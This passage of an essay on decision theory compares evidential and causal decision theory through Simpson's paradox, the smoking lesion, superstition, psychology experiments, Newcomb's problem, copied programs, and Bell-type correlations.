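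Philosophers of causation have known of such cases for decades. Nancy Cartwright imagined a population in which smokers exercise more than non-smokers, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking damages it. Smokers would then have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, gives a similar example in which smokers might get less lung cancer overall if they were less likely to have been exposed to asbestos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a real case from early Covid-19 figures, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

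How often reversals occur depends on how people come to act as they do. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of a reversal in a randomly generated table was no more than about 3%. A reversal requires a background factor that is correlated with both the act and the outcome, so randomised trials prevent reversals, apart from chance imbalances. But when patients choose their own treatment, the sickest often have the most reason to seek it.

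Reversals also bear on the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that an event had happened or that it had not, you should also prefer it when you don't know. In 1972, Colin Blyth offered Simpson's paradox as a counterexample. A bettor might prefer to bet on a treated patient if told which of two hospitals the patient was in, whichever it was, but on an untreated patient if not told. In Pearl's causal version of the principle, which avoids this counterexample, an action that raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation must raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change how people are distributed among the subpopulations.

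That proviso separates the good argument for the drug from the Idle Argument, which has the same form. "The drug is better if my case is severe and better if it is mild, so it is better" is sound because taking the drug doesn't make anyone's case severe. "Not calling the doctor is better if I will recover and better if I won't, so it is better" is unsound because calling the doctor affects whether the patient recovers. If the proviso required probabilistic independence instead, it would rule out both arguments, since taking the drug is evidence about severity.

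### The evidentialist's repair

EDT uses an agent's own credences, which need not match the frequencies in a population. *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* holds that the alleged counterexamples to the sure-thing principle are spurious and that the real difficulty is inferring probabilities from data. An evidentialist can say the same about the drug. A patient who knows their case is severe should compare 0.5 with 0.3, and one who knows it is mild should compare 0.9 with 0.7. In both cases, EDT counts the full benefit of 0.2.

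The patient doesn't even need to know how severe their case is. Let r be their credence that it is severe, and suppose that learning their own choice would not change r. Then the probability of recovery is 0.9 − 0.4r if they take the drug and 0.7 − 0.4r if they don't, a difference of 0.2 for every r. Patients who know their own reasons can meet this condition. If severe cases take the drug more often only because they are in more pain, a patient who already knows how much pain they are in learns nothing more about severity from their choice. This is the tickle defence again, and its success depends on how well agents know their own motives.

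It is harder to decide which facts to condition on. Suppose the factor in the table is a complication that the drug can cause, rather than severity. The drug raises the probability of the complication from 0.25 to 0.75, and the complication lowers the chance of recovery by 0.4. All the numbers in the table stay the same, but the drug now has no overall effect on recovery, and 0.6 against 0.6 is the correct comparison. Conditioning on the complication would make the drug look better than it is. Hitchcock similarly warns that if smoking causes cancer only by leaving pollutants in the lungs, it will appear harmless to anyone who holds the pollutants fixed. No statistics about these three variables can distinguish the two versions, so one has to know whether the third factor influences the act or results from it.

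An agent who is still deciding has some protection against this error. Under EDT, they condition on what they know, and they normally don't know the effects of an act they haven't done. But the patient still needs causal knowledge to determine whether the 400 earlier patients differ because of what led them to take the drug or because of what the drug did to them.

### Systems best left alone

Vassend argues that in some ordinary cases, conditioning on background factors cannot make EDT reason as CDT does. Suppose someone with no technical skill has a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. With no repair shop nearby, they must either try to fix it or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is clearly better, and Vassend reconstructs the reasoning as the claims that leaving the computer alone does not affect the probability that it works well and that interfering with it in any way lowers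 that probability.

In Vassend's abstract model, a hidden condition U has two states of roughly equal probability, a component X usually matches U, and the system works well exactly when they match. In a home with a thermostat, for example, U is the weather, cold or warm, and X is the heating, on or off. Suppose that if the owner leaves the thermostat alone, the heating matches the weather, and the house is comfortable, with probability 0.9. If the owner jams the heating on or off, the house is comfortable only when the weather happens to suit, with probability 0.5. Both probabilities hold in CDT because leaving the thermostat alone changes nothing in the causal diagram, while jamming the heating removes the arrow from the weather to the heating.

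The natural translation into EDT is that P(comfort|leave alone) equals P(comfort), while P(comfort|jam on) and P(comfort|jam off) are lower. But these claims can't all be true, because P(comfort) is a weighted average of the three conditional probabilities, and an average can't equal one of its components and exceed all the others. For example, if the owner gives leaving the system alone a credence of 0.8 and each kind of jamming 0.1, then P(comfort) is 0.82, and learning that they will leave it alone raises it to 0.9. Conditioning on some background fact doesn't help, because the same averaging holds given that fact.

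Vassend assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to an agent's acts would fit the agent's other credences, not that the agent has credences about those acts. The contradiction arises only if this assignment also gives interfering a probability above 0, which is reasonable to require of someone who is still making up their mind. If leaving the system alone has a probability of 1, the average is 0.9 and both claims hold.

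EDT still gives the right advice, since it compares 0.9 with 0.5. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can arrive at these figures but objects that the evidentialist loses a natural way of forming beliefs. If the computer fails about once every three weeks, it is natural to have a credence of 2/3 that it will run without failing next week. But an EDT agent's unconditional credence must also reflect how likely they are to tinker with the computer.

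This drawback seems small. The record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so an evidentialist can use it directly to set their credence in a good week, conditional on leaving the computer alone, at 2/3. If the probability of a good week after an attempted repair is 1/2, and the owner gives a credence of 0.1 to attempting one, their overall credence in a good week is 0.65. A CDT agent who took the same forecast of their own behaviour into account would also arrive at 0.65. Both would choose by comparing 2/3 with 1/2.

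Vassend has a better objection, which is about where evidentialists get their probability of comfort after interfering with the thermostat. In the thermostat's ordinary record, the house is comfortable 90% of the time when the heating is on. An owner who conditioned on "the heating is on" would expect the same after jamming it on and see no harm in it. To get 0.5, the owner must know that jamming it breaks the link with the weather. Vassend argues that if evidentialists may use any causal reasoning they like, the dispute with CDT disappears, because they could stipulate that P(cancer|smoking) equals P(cancer|do smoking).

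That conclusion is too strong. An evidentialist's credences must fit their evidence, so someone with good evidence that people who choose as they do tend to have the smoking gene cannot dismiss that evidence by stipulation. The examples do count against keeping causal beliefs out of decision-making altogether, an older hope that Vassend attributes to many evidentialists. But they contain no causal correlation that E omits. Jamming the heating, rather than leaving it alone, changes the probability of comfort on both readings of "probability".

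### The repaired bound

The masked drug does show that C ⊆ E is false as it stands, and the remedy is to compare the sets given the relevant background facts. Let K be a partition of background states, such as severe and mild, that meets the same conditions as the factor L in the earlier formula for P(O|do A). If each act has some probability in each state, then

P(O|do A) − P(O|do not-A) = sum over k of P(k) × [P(O|A, k) − P(O|not-A, k)]

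If the left side is not zero, at least one of the differences in square brackets is not zero. So if doing A would change the chance of O, learning that the agent does A changes the credence in O given at least one background state. For the drug, both differences are 0.2.

Let E* contain every pair in E, together with every pair that is evidential given some state in K. Then C ⊆ E* always holds, and the repaired ordering is

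C ⊆ R ⊆ E*

A neutral statement of the bounds has to leave room for both EDT and CDT, so it can't hold K fixed throughout and use only the correlations that remain within each state. Doing so would settle the dispute in favour of CDT by definition, because the brain state in Newcomb's problem is a background fact of this kind and screens off the choice from the million.

"Not-A" also needs care when there are more than two options, because it combines several alternatives. In one of Hitchcock's examples, patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. If the placebo and the strong dose are equally likely, patients who do not take the moderate dose recover with probability 0.55, so the moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. If five patients take the placebo for every two who take the strong dose, that probability is exactly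 0.4, and the moderate dose appears to have no effect. Hitchcock remarks that a doctor would be foolish to withhold the moderate dose for this reason from a patient who can't afford the strong one. The solution is to compare the act with each available alternative separately, which for this patient means comparing 0.4 with 0.2.

The repaired ordering still doesn't record a correlation's sign or size, so it doesn't rule out the reversed case, in which the raw figures make the drug look harmful. To avoid negligence in substance, a theory must also count in the drug's favor the 0.2 that it adds in each state.

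## Why correlations without evidence must be left out

The upper bound, R ⊆ E, forbids a theory to count an outcome that the act gives no evidence about. The argument for it has two premises:

1. An outcome favours one act over another only if its probability differs between supposing that the agent does the one and supposing that they do the other.
2. Supposing an act can change an outcome's probability in only two ways: doing the act may change the outcome's chance, or learning that the agent does it may be evidence about the outcome.

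If an outcome is equally likely whichever act you choose, it gives you no reason to choose one act over another. Suppose you have a 0.001 chance of winning $1,000 in a lottery whichever tie you wear. The prize adds $1 to the expected value of wearing each tie, so it cancels when you compare them.

The argument lets an agent ignore an outcome only if that outcome is worth the same alongside each act, as the lottery prize is. Rain doesn't meet this condition when the agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For someone who has read the forecast, carrying one neither causes rain nor indicates it, but the chance of rain is still a reason to carry one. The agent cares about getting wet, and the probability of that differs between the acts. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a value of −1 and getting wet has a value of −5. If the probability of rain is 0.3, carrying is worth −1 and not carrying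 is worth −1.5. If it is 0.1, the values are −1 and −0.5. Similarly, handing over money doesn't change whether you borrowed it, but doing so repays a loan only if you did.

The agent also has to compare acts with each other, not with her present expectations. The owner of Vassend's unreliable computer has a reason to leave it alone only because tinkering would make things worse.

EDT and CDT are both consistent with the claim that an act can matter in only two ways. Theories that tell agents to choose policies in advance are harder to reconcile with it, since some of them let a correlation guide an agent who can already see what is in the boxes.

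The argument establishes only that R ⊆ C ∪ E, the set of pairs that are causal, evidential or both. It therefore doesn't exclude masked causes, which are in C but not in E. This bound is slightly tighter than the repaired one, R ⊆ E*. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.7 for people with one blood type and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 for people with another. The types are equally common, and people's choices about the drug are unrelated to their type. Taking the drug and recovering form a pair in E*, because the pair is evidential given either type. But a patient who doesn't know their type has a 0.5 chance of recovery with or without the drug. They have a reason to get a blood test, but no reason to take the drug.

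### Two kinds of superstition

People use "superstition" for two different errors. Epistemic superstition is believing in a correlation or causal link that the evidence doesn't support, and better evidence corrects it. Practical superstition is believing correctly in a correlation but giving it undue weight in a choice, which better evidence doesn't correct.

Suppose a smoker scrubs the stains off their fingers. If they do it because they think stains cause cancer, they are epistemically superstitious. If they know that the stains are only a sign, but scrub them off to have the fingers of someone at low risk, they are practically superstitious. Scrubbing for this second reason is irrational according to both EDT and CDT. Clean fingers are no evidence about cancer to someone who knows that they smoke and why their fingers are clean, so the correlation is in neither C nor E.

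The smoking lesion is more contentious because its correlation is in E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the causal theorist's principle that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. On that principle, giving up smoking because of the lesion is also practical superstition. An evidentialist can accept the upper bound and still reject this principle, because the bound doesn't imply it.

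Prayers for rain can involve either error. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) compares church records of prayers in the Spanish city of Murcia from 1600 to 1836 with the town council's separate records of notable rainfall. A prayer within the past month predicted a 71% increase in the probability of notable rain on a given day. The prayers predicted rain without causing it because rain in Murcia becomes more likely as a dry spell goes on, and the church tended to start praying during droughts and continue until rain fell.

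A simplified example shows how this produces a correlation. Suppose that, of 100 dry days, 80 come early in a drought and have a 2% chance of rain, while 20 come late and have a 5% chance. The church prays on 10 of the late days. The chance of rain is then 5% on days with prayer and (80 × 2% + 10 × 5%) / 90, or about 2.3%, on days without. Among late days alone, the chance is 5% with or without prayer.

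A villager who heard the prayers and expected rain would be reasoning well. One who concluded that the prayers caused the rain would be epistemically superstitious. A priest who knew why prayer and rain were correlated, but still prayed to make rain more likely, would be practically superstitious. In the simplified example, the prayer isn't even evidence of coming rain for the priest, who already knows how long the drought has lasted. The real church may also have used other signs, since its prayers still predicted rain after the researchers allowed for recent rainfall.

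### Whose probabilities fix E?

Whether a rain dancer breaks the upper bound depends on whose probabilities define E. Suppose the dancer's credence in rain today is 0.5 given a dance and 0.1 given no dance, but their evidence supports 0.05 either way.

| Probabilities that fix E | Is the pair of dancing and rain in E? | Does counting it break the upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The dancer's actual credences | Yes | No |
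| The credences the evidence supports | No | Yes |
| Population frequencies | Only if dances tend to come when rain is likelier | Depends on the climate and the timing |

Using frequencies gives the oddest result. Two dancers with the same beliefs, evidence and reasoning would be classified differently because they lived in different climates. Waiting for a drought would make a dance a sign of rain in Murcia, but not in Hokkaido in Japan, home of the Ainu, where the daily chance of rain is roughly the same however long it has been dry.

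People seem to respond to these frequencies. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues gathered accounts of rainmaking for 1,208 ethnic groups. Where the chance of rain rises during a dry spell, about 44% of groups prayed for rain, compared with about 30% where it does not. This suggests that many rainmakers wrongly inferred causation from a real correlation.

That leaves the agent's actual credences and the credences that the agent's evidence supports. The actual credences are better for judging a theory of choice. EDT and CDT take credences as inputs, so if a dancer applies either theory perfectly to bad credences, the fault is in the credences. Whether the dancer should have had them is a separate question. The drawback of using actual credences is that the upper bound then does not restrain people with strange beliefs.

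Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective without formally separating them from objective ones, and adds to the formulas a variable M that represents the agent's own model of the world. An EDT agent then maximises E(U|A=a; M), which may differ from the true average utility among people who do the act.

### From a frequency to one patient

Even an agent who knows the true frequencies can't simply adopt them as credences about their own act. The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* describes a farmer who wants rain for a distant field. Rain is more likely given that the lawn is wet, and turning on the sprinkler is sure to make the lawn wet, but it doesn't follow that rain is more likely given that the sprinkler is on. The post also gives the example of a fair die. The probability of rolling a 4 is 1/6, or 1/3 given an even number.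 Rolling a 2 guarantees an even number, but the probability of a 4 given a 2 is zero.

So an EDT farmer who knows how sprinklers work leaves the sprinkler off. According to the post, a farmer who knew only the two original facts would be right to turn it on, because those facts would be the best evidence the farmer had.

A commenter replied with a real case of Simpson's paradox. Doctors give HIV drugs mostly to the sickest patients, so patients who take them may die more often than others even if the drugs help. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, analysed the records of 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started taking the drug zidovudine and 750 died. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men who were not on it. A low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, made a man more likely both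 to start the drug and to die.

Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3. But their health continued to change, and the drug affected their CD4 counts, so adjusting for later counts could have hidden some of the drug's benefit. Hernán and colleagues instead gave more weight to men whose treatment was unusual for their health. For example, a very sick man who went untreated also represented similar men who had started the drug. In the reweighted data, health no longer predicted who started treatment, and the ratio fell to 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.0. If the researchers had measured all the common causes, the drug reduced the death rate by about 30%.

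A patient who put the ratio of 3.6 into EDT's formula would refuse the drug. They would be wrongly treating themselves as a random draw from the men who took it. Those men were sicker on average, but the choice doesn't affect how sick this patient already is, and they may well have their own test results.

Everyone belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome varies between them, so it isn't obvious which frequency should guide a particular person. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A group's frequency is a good guide only if the person knows nothing relevant that sets them apart from its typical member. Someone deciding what to do usually does know something that sets them apart in this way, namely their reasons.

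Another commenter in the same debate imagined a vaccine that protects everyone but is taken mostly by a high-risk group, so vaccinated people get infected more often overall. A parent who doesn't know which group their child is in can't base the choice on that. The choice is therefore no evidence about the child's group, and the parent should count the vaccine's full benefit.

The post's author answered that someone who knew only the frequencies should refuse the vaccine because, for all they knew, choosing it might move the child into the high-risk group. That answer is consistent, but real parents also know something about why they are choosing and what vaccines do.

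Sjölander points out that the expectations in EDT and CDT, as usually written, are averages over a population, and proposes a "personal decision theory" that maximises the agent's own expected utility under an intervention. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. If everyone follows the population average, everyone smokes and 60% get their better result, whereas everyone would get it if they knew their own case perfectly. Sjölander notes that the evidential and causal expectations coincide under such perfect knowledge. Nobody has such knowledge, so real agents must rely on a group larger than themselves and smaller than the whole population.

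The group must also contain people who choose in a similar way to the agent. In Sjölander's model of the smoking lesion, the lesion affects neither which decision theory people follow nor what they believe. If everyone followed EDT or CDT, their theory and beliefs would determine whether they smoked, and the lesion would make no difference. The correlation must then come from people who decide in some other way, so an agent who follows either theory needs a reason to think that it also applies to their own choice. According to the forum post, Newcomb's problem is different because an accurate predictor forecasts the choice whatever the agent's reasons are.

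### Acting to get a good sign

Psychologists have tested whether people choose acts for what those acts indicate. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, the participants heard that people have one of two types of heart and that one type goes with a longer life. Half heard that people with the better heart tolerate cold for longer after exercise, and the other half heard the opposite. After exercise, participants' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard indicated a long life.

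EDT doesn't straightforwardly endorse this reasoning, though it looks like evidential reasoning. A person with either type of heart can keep their arm in the water in order to look healthy. If they know that this is their motive, the extra seconds give them no evidence about which type they have, and the pair of holding on and living long is in neither C nor E.

The behaviour makes more sense if people hide the motive from themselves. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, which used a similar design, women changed their pain tolerance when it was supposed to indicate how good their skin would be in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that people are unsure how much of an act was free choice and how much was due to factors outside their control, and shift their belief towards whichever account suits them. Sloman, Fernbach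 and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people can treat their own interventions as observations only when the situation is vague enough to allow both descriptions. They tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

If that is right, the cold-water participants were epistemically superstitious about themselves. Holding on was evidence of a healthy heart given the credences they managed to keep, but not given the credences their evidence supported.

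Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment asked 315 undergraduates about an imaginary election. According to the Wikisum notes, the electorate had 4 million supporters of each of two parties and 4 million independents. Some participants read that the independents would decide the result, and others read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. More participants in the second group said they would vote, although one vote had the same causal effect in both cases.

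Here, your vote can remain evidence of how others will act even when you know your motive, because like-minded people may be reasoning in the same way. If learning that you will vote raises your estimate of your party's turnout by a tenth of a percentage point, you expect 4,000 more votes, although you cast only one. But the notes also report that participants in the turnout condition were more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters. Some may have held this false causal belief, in which case CDT would also have recommended voting. The election was also hypothetical, so voting took no effort.

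The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a cleaner comparison. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had people play a series of these games, each against a different opponent. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, players sometimes learned the opponent's choice as a "bonus" before making their own. Many players defected when they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. *Eristic reasoning* puts the cooperation rate at 37% when the opponent's choice was unknown.

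This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, but an EDT agent could follow it. Once you know what the opponent has done, your own choice is no longer evidence about it. Until then, your cooperation may be a sign that someone similar will cooperate too. Shafir and Tversky's own explanation, which they also apply to choices in Newcomb's problem, is that people under uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility separately. They call it "quasi-magical thinking" when people act as if their choice could influence something they don't really believe it influences.

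Later results are mixed. *Brainwave Phase Stability* tabulates seven Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. In four of them, players defected less often when they didn't know the opponent's choice than when they knew it, whether that was to cooperate or defect. In the clearest case, the defection rate was 63% when the choice was unknown, against 77% and 80% when it was known. The other three experiments did not show this pattern.

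Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, did find the effect in 72 students who each played 150 rounds. The students defected in 80.1% of rounds against a known defector, 69.9% against a known cooperator and 64.1% when they didn't know which they faced. Xin and colleagues used choices and response times to separate an initial leaning towards cooperation from the preference that builds up during deliberation. The initial leaning was weaker against known defectors, which helps to explain why students defected most against them. But it was about the same against known cooperators as against unknown opponents, so it can't explain why students cooperated most when they didn't know.

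Could the players have been following EDT? Let a be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as you, whichever choice that is. EDT favours cooperation when

a × (R − P) > (1 − a) × (T − S)

where R is your payoff if both cooperate, P if both defect, T if only you defect and S if only you cooperate. In the games of Xin and colleagues, R − P averaged 12.42 and T − S averaged 49.38, so a would have to exceed about 0.80. Two strangers who each cooperated 36% of the time, independently of each other, would make the same choice only about 54% of the time. Players who cooperated for evidential reasons must therefore have thought that anonymous strangers resembled them very closely. Many probably had simpler motives, since the students cooperated in 30% of rounds even when they knew that the opponent had already cooperated and their own choice could tell them nothing.

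## Is causal decision theory negligent?

CDT leaves out every correlation in E but not in C, so it is negligent if any of these should count. The best-known candidate comes from Newcomb's problem, where people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000. CDT recommends taking both, so its defenders have to explain why that is the better choice even though the people who make it usually end up poorer.

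### Who gets the million

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells presents the taunt as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average than people who follow CDT, and according to the argument, the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not. Wells warns against a shorter version, on which one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return. With a 90% accurate predictor, the expected returns are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, but these are the values EDT assigns to the two acts, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept them as a measure of rationality.

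Since Gibbard and Harper, causal theorists have answered that the predictor set the $1,000,000 aside for one-boxers before anyone chose. In Wells's example, an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month nearly always makes $1,000,000, and a green-eyed player who takes both nearly always makes $1,000. The blue-eyed player is richer because of their eye color, and would be richer still if they took both boxes. Newcomb's predictor could likewise fill the box for people with a brain property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. One-boxers would then usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum, while two-boxers would usually choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the larger.

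The comparison with the eye-colour game shows that wealth can come from something other than good choices. But players in that game know the colour of their own eyes, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice itself is evidence about the brain property. The reply also assumes that an agent's opportunities are whatever the agent cannot cause. An evidentialist has no reason to accept this, especially if they judge decision theories by how well their followers do, as the philosopher Preston Greene does.

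### A game with equal chances

Lewis looked for a case in which causal theorists would end up richer and regretfully concluded that there was none, but Wells offers one. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems pointless. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the player to pay. In the other two cases, another fair coin determines whether the light is on. Players may look at the light before choosing, but must pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

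If the predictor is perfect, the average results, before any fee, are:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

A buyer who sees the light on must have the cheque, because the predictor turns the light off for buyers with the invoice. Someone who sees it on and takes the box for free has the cheque with probability 2/3. So an EDT agent who sees the light on will buy, and they will also buy if it is off. Before looking, though, the agent would rather take the box for free. They foresee that they would buy after looking, so they pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then take the box for free, losing an average of $1,000 a game. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free either way and gains an average of $1,000. The coin gave both agents the same chances, so Wells blames the difference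 on EDT's advice.

An evidentialist might say that she loses because she can't commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causal theorist can't make that commitment either and still does better, so the inability can't explain the difference between them.

The table also contains a Simpson reversal. Buyers do better than non-buyers under each light but worse overall, because the light is on for only 25% of buyers and for 75% of non-buyers. An evidentialist could therefore repeat the old taunt that buyers are richer, as long as the comparison is between players who have seen the same light. But this is little help to an agent who would pay $2,000 to avoid becoming one of those buyers. Wells has found a real disadvantage of EDT, but it doesn't follow that CDT is right to ignore every correlation it ignores. Some cases against CDT don't involve anyone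 who hands out rewards.

### Two runs of one program

Suppose you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes an exact copy of you, places it far away in identical surroundings and lets each of you either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. If you both send, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both take, you each get $1,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because taking gets you $1,000 more whatever the copy does.

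CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. If you are 99% confident that the copy will take the $1,000, then sending is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000. Changing your confidence changes both figures but not the $1,000 gap between them, so CDT recommends taking, and two CDT programs get $1,000 each.

The argument for sending is that you settle what your copy does. If you write a word on the wall, the same word appears on the copy's wall, and if you send the money, so does the copy. The $10,000 figure therefore gives weight to an outcome that cannot happen, in which you send and the copy takes. A critic may object that the copy's program and surroundings have already fixed its choice, but yours have fixed your choice too. Compatibilists, who hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it, think your choice is still up to you, so they need some reason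 to say that the same earlier events put the copy's choice out of your control.

Causal theorists can reply that your deliberation produces your choice, while a separate process that you cannot affect produces the copy's, so you only find out about the copy's choice. They can also object that the argument proves too much. It rules out the two outcomes in which the copies choose differently because they are impossible. But the program has only one possible output in these surroundings, so one of the two matching outcomes is also impossible.

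The best answer is that you know the copies cannot differ, but you don't yet know which matching outcome is impossible. That is a good reason not to expect $10,000 from sending. But it concerns what you know, and causal theorists deny that an act's value depends on what you would learn from it. So the argument doesn't refute CDT on its own terms, though it makes those terms seem harder to accept. The reply about reserved riches is also less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, because the only person who could be withholding the million is running your program.

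When the copying is imperfect, the case for sending is weaker as a proof but hardly weaker as a reason to send. If the two choices match with probability 0.9, EDT values sending at $900,000 and taking at $101,000, but all four outcomes are now possible. Anyone who still recommends sending must count the copy's choice simply because your choice is evidence about it. On that basis, any match probability above 0.5005 is enough to favor sending.

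### Bets on the past and on the laws

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix every choice, so any choice is evidence about them. Arif Ahmed has used this to construct bets that CDT seems to get wrong. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) discuss a bet on P, the proposition that the universe was in a particular state at some past time and that particular laws hold. The agent knows that P's truth would determine that they take Bet 2, and that its falsity would determine that they take Bet 1.

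| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | +$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$2 | −$10 |

Neither bet affects P, and Bet 1 pays more in both columns, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But Bet 1 can only win $1, while Bet 2 is sure to win $2. This case has the same structure as Hedden's bet on a logical entailment, except that an ordinary fact about the past and the laws replaces the entailment.

In another of their examples, with higher stakes, Simone is convinced of determinism and has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition H about the past. If she accepts a bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. With her present credences, CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Simone also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. So she cannot win the car and can only lose $10 or decline the bet.

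Ahmed's companion case is a bet on the laws themselves. In a simple version, you are 99% confident in a deterministic theory L, and you win $1 for correctly answering whether L is true. On Lewis's view of counterfactuals, if you had answered differently, the past would have been the same and a small breach of the laws would have led to the different answer. Suppose L is true and determines that you answer "yes". You win, but if you had answered "no", L would have been false, so you would still have won. Now suppose L is true and determines that you answer "no". You lose, and you would also have lost by answering "yes", because L would then have been false. The two answers therefore do equally well if L is true, and "no" does better if L is false. On this reading, CDT recommends answering "no", which is 99% likely to lose.

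Sandgren and Williamson's Selective Causal Decision Theory gives no weight to outcomes that would involve breaking the laws. For each act A, the agent first strikes out every dependency hypothesis K under which doing A would break the laws. The agent then replaces P(K) with P(K | not D), where D is the claim that one of the hypotheses struck out for A is true, and calculates expected utility as in CDT. For Bet 1, only "P false" survives, so the bet is worth $1. For Bet 2, only "P true" survives, so it is worth $2. Simone's bet is worth −$10. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the agent strikes out nothing and so still takes both boxes.

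Sandgren and Williamson insist that the theory is still causal. On their view, Simone should ignore the car because it is futile to try to win it, not because accepting the bet would be bad news about H. This rationale differs from EDT's but has the same effect on the relevance set in these cases. P has probability 0 in the evaluation of Bet 1 and probability 1 in the evaluation of Bet 2, although neither bet influences P, so a non-causal correlation is guiding the choice. Adopting their proposal means conceding that unmodified CDT is negligent about these bets. The proposal is meant to keep that concession small, as is Kment's theory, by other means.

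Some causal theorists concede nothing, because they think an agent who faces such a bet has no decision to make. Sobel argues that the agent cannot consistently regard both acts as open. Sandgren and Williamson point out that, if determinism is true, only one act is ever compatible with the past and the laws, so Sobel's reasoning may imply that no one ever makes a decision. Joyce's more careful version excludes only problems in which the payoffs depend on the very facts that determine the choice, so choices about umbrellas and exams still count as decisions.

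One reply to Joyce uses a choice among three acts, where each of three hypotheses rules out a different one of the acts and permits the other two. The first act pays 100 under the hypothesis that rules it out and nothing otherwise. The second and third acts each pay 10 under both of the hypotheses that permit them. If the hypotheses are equally likely, CDT at first values the first act at 33.3 and the others at 6.7, so it favours the one act that cannot pay anything. Two acts are open whichever hypothesis is true, so it is hard to deny that there is a decision to make. The selective theory correctly values the acts at 0, 10 and 10.

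The difficulty with the selective theory is deciding how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before excluding it. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty or using a threshold such as 0.99, and leave the question open. In the case of the exact copies, suppose you are certain that you and your copy run the same program in the same surroundings. The theory then seems to exclude both outcomes in which you act differently, and so to recommend sending the $1,000,000. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a copying error, the version that requires certainty restores those outcomes and recommends taking $1,000. A threshold would only move this abrupt change to a lower level of certainty.

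### Entangled particles

Physicists can produce pairs of particles whose correlations no ordinary common cause can explain. Two distant detectors might each have settings 1, 2 and 3, and show red or green when a particle arrives. The colours always match when the settings are the same, but match only a quarter of the time when the settings differ. An ordinary common cause would be a list of instructions that both particles carry from their source, such as "red on 1, red on 2, green on 3". With three settings and only two colours, every list gives the same colour to at least two settings. So if the lists do not vary with the settings, the match rates for the three pairs of different settings must add up to at least 1. The observed rates add up to 0.75. This is a simple form of the theorem that John Bell proved in 1964.

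In 2010, the physicist Eric Cavalcanti used Bell's theorem to construct a quantum analogue of Newcomb's problem. The hidden list corresponds to the contents of the opaque box, and the choice of settings corresponds to the choice of boxes. CDT weights each possible list by the agent's unconditional credence in it, so the weights are the same for every choice of settings. Bell's limit applies to those weights. For at least one pair of different settings, a CDT agent must therefore treat a match as at least 1/3 likely, even after seeing a million experiments in which it happened 1/4 of the time.

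That leads to a losing bet. Suppose the agent can choose any two different settings and bet $1 that the colours will match, for a payout of $3.50. Under CDT, the bet is worth at least $3.50/3 − $1 for some pair, a gain of about 17 cents. Under EDT, which uses the observed rate, it is worth $3.50/4 − $1, a loss of 12.5 cents. An agent who accepts 800 such bets should expect to lose about $100.

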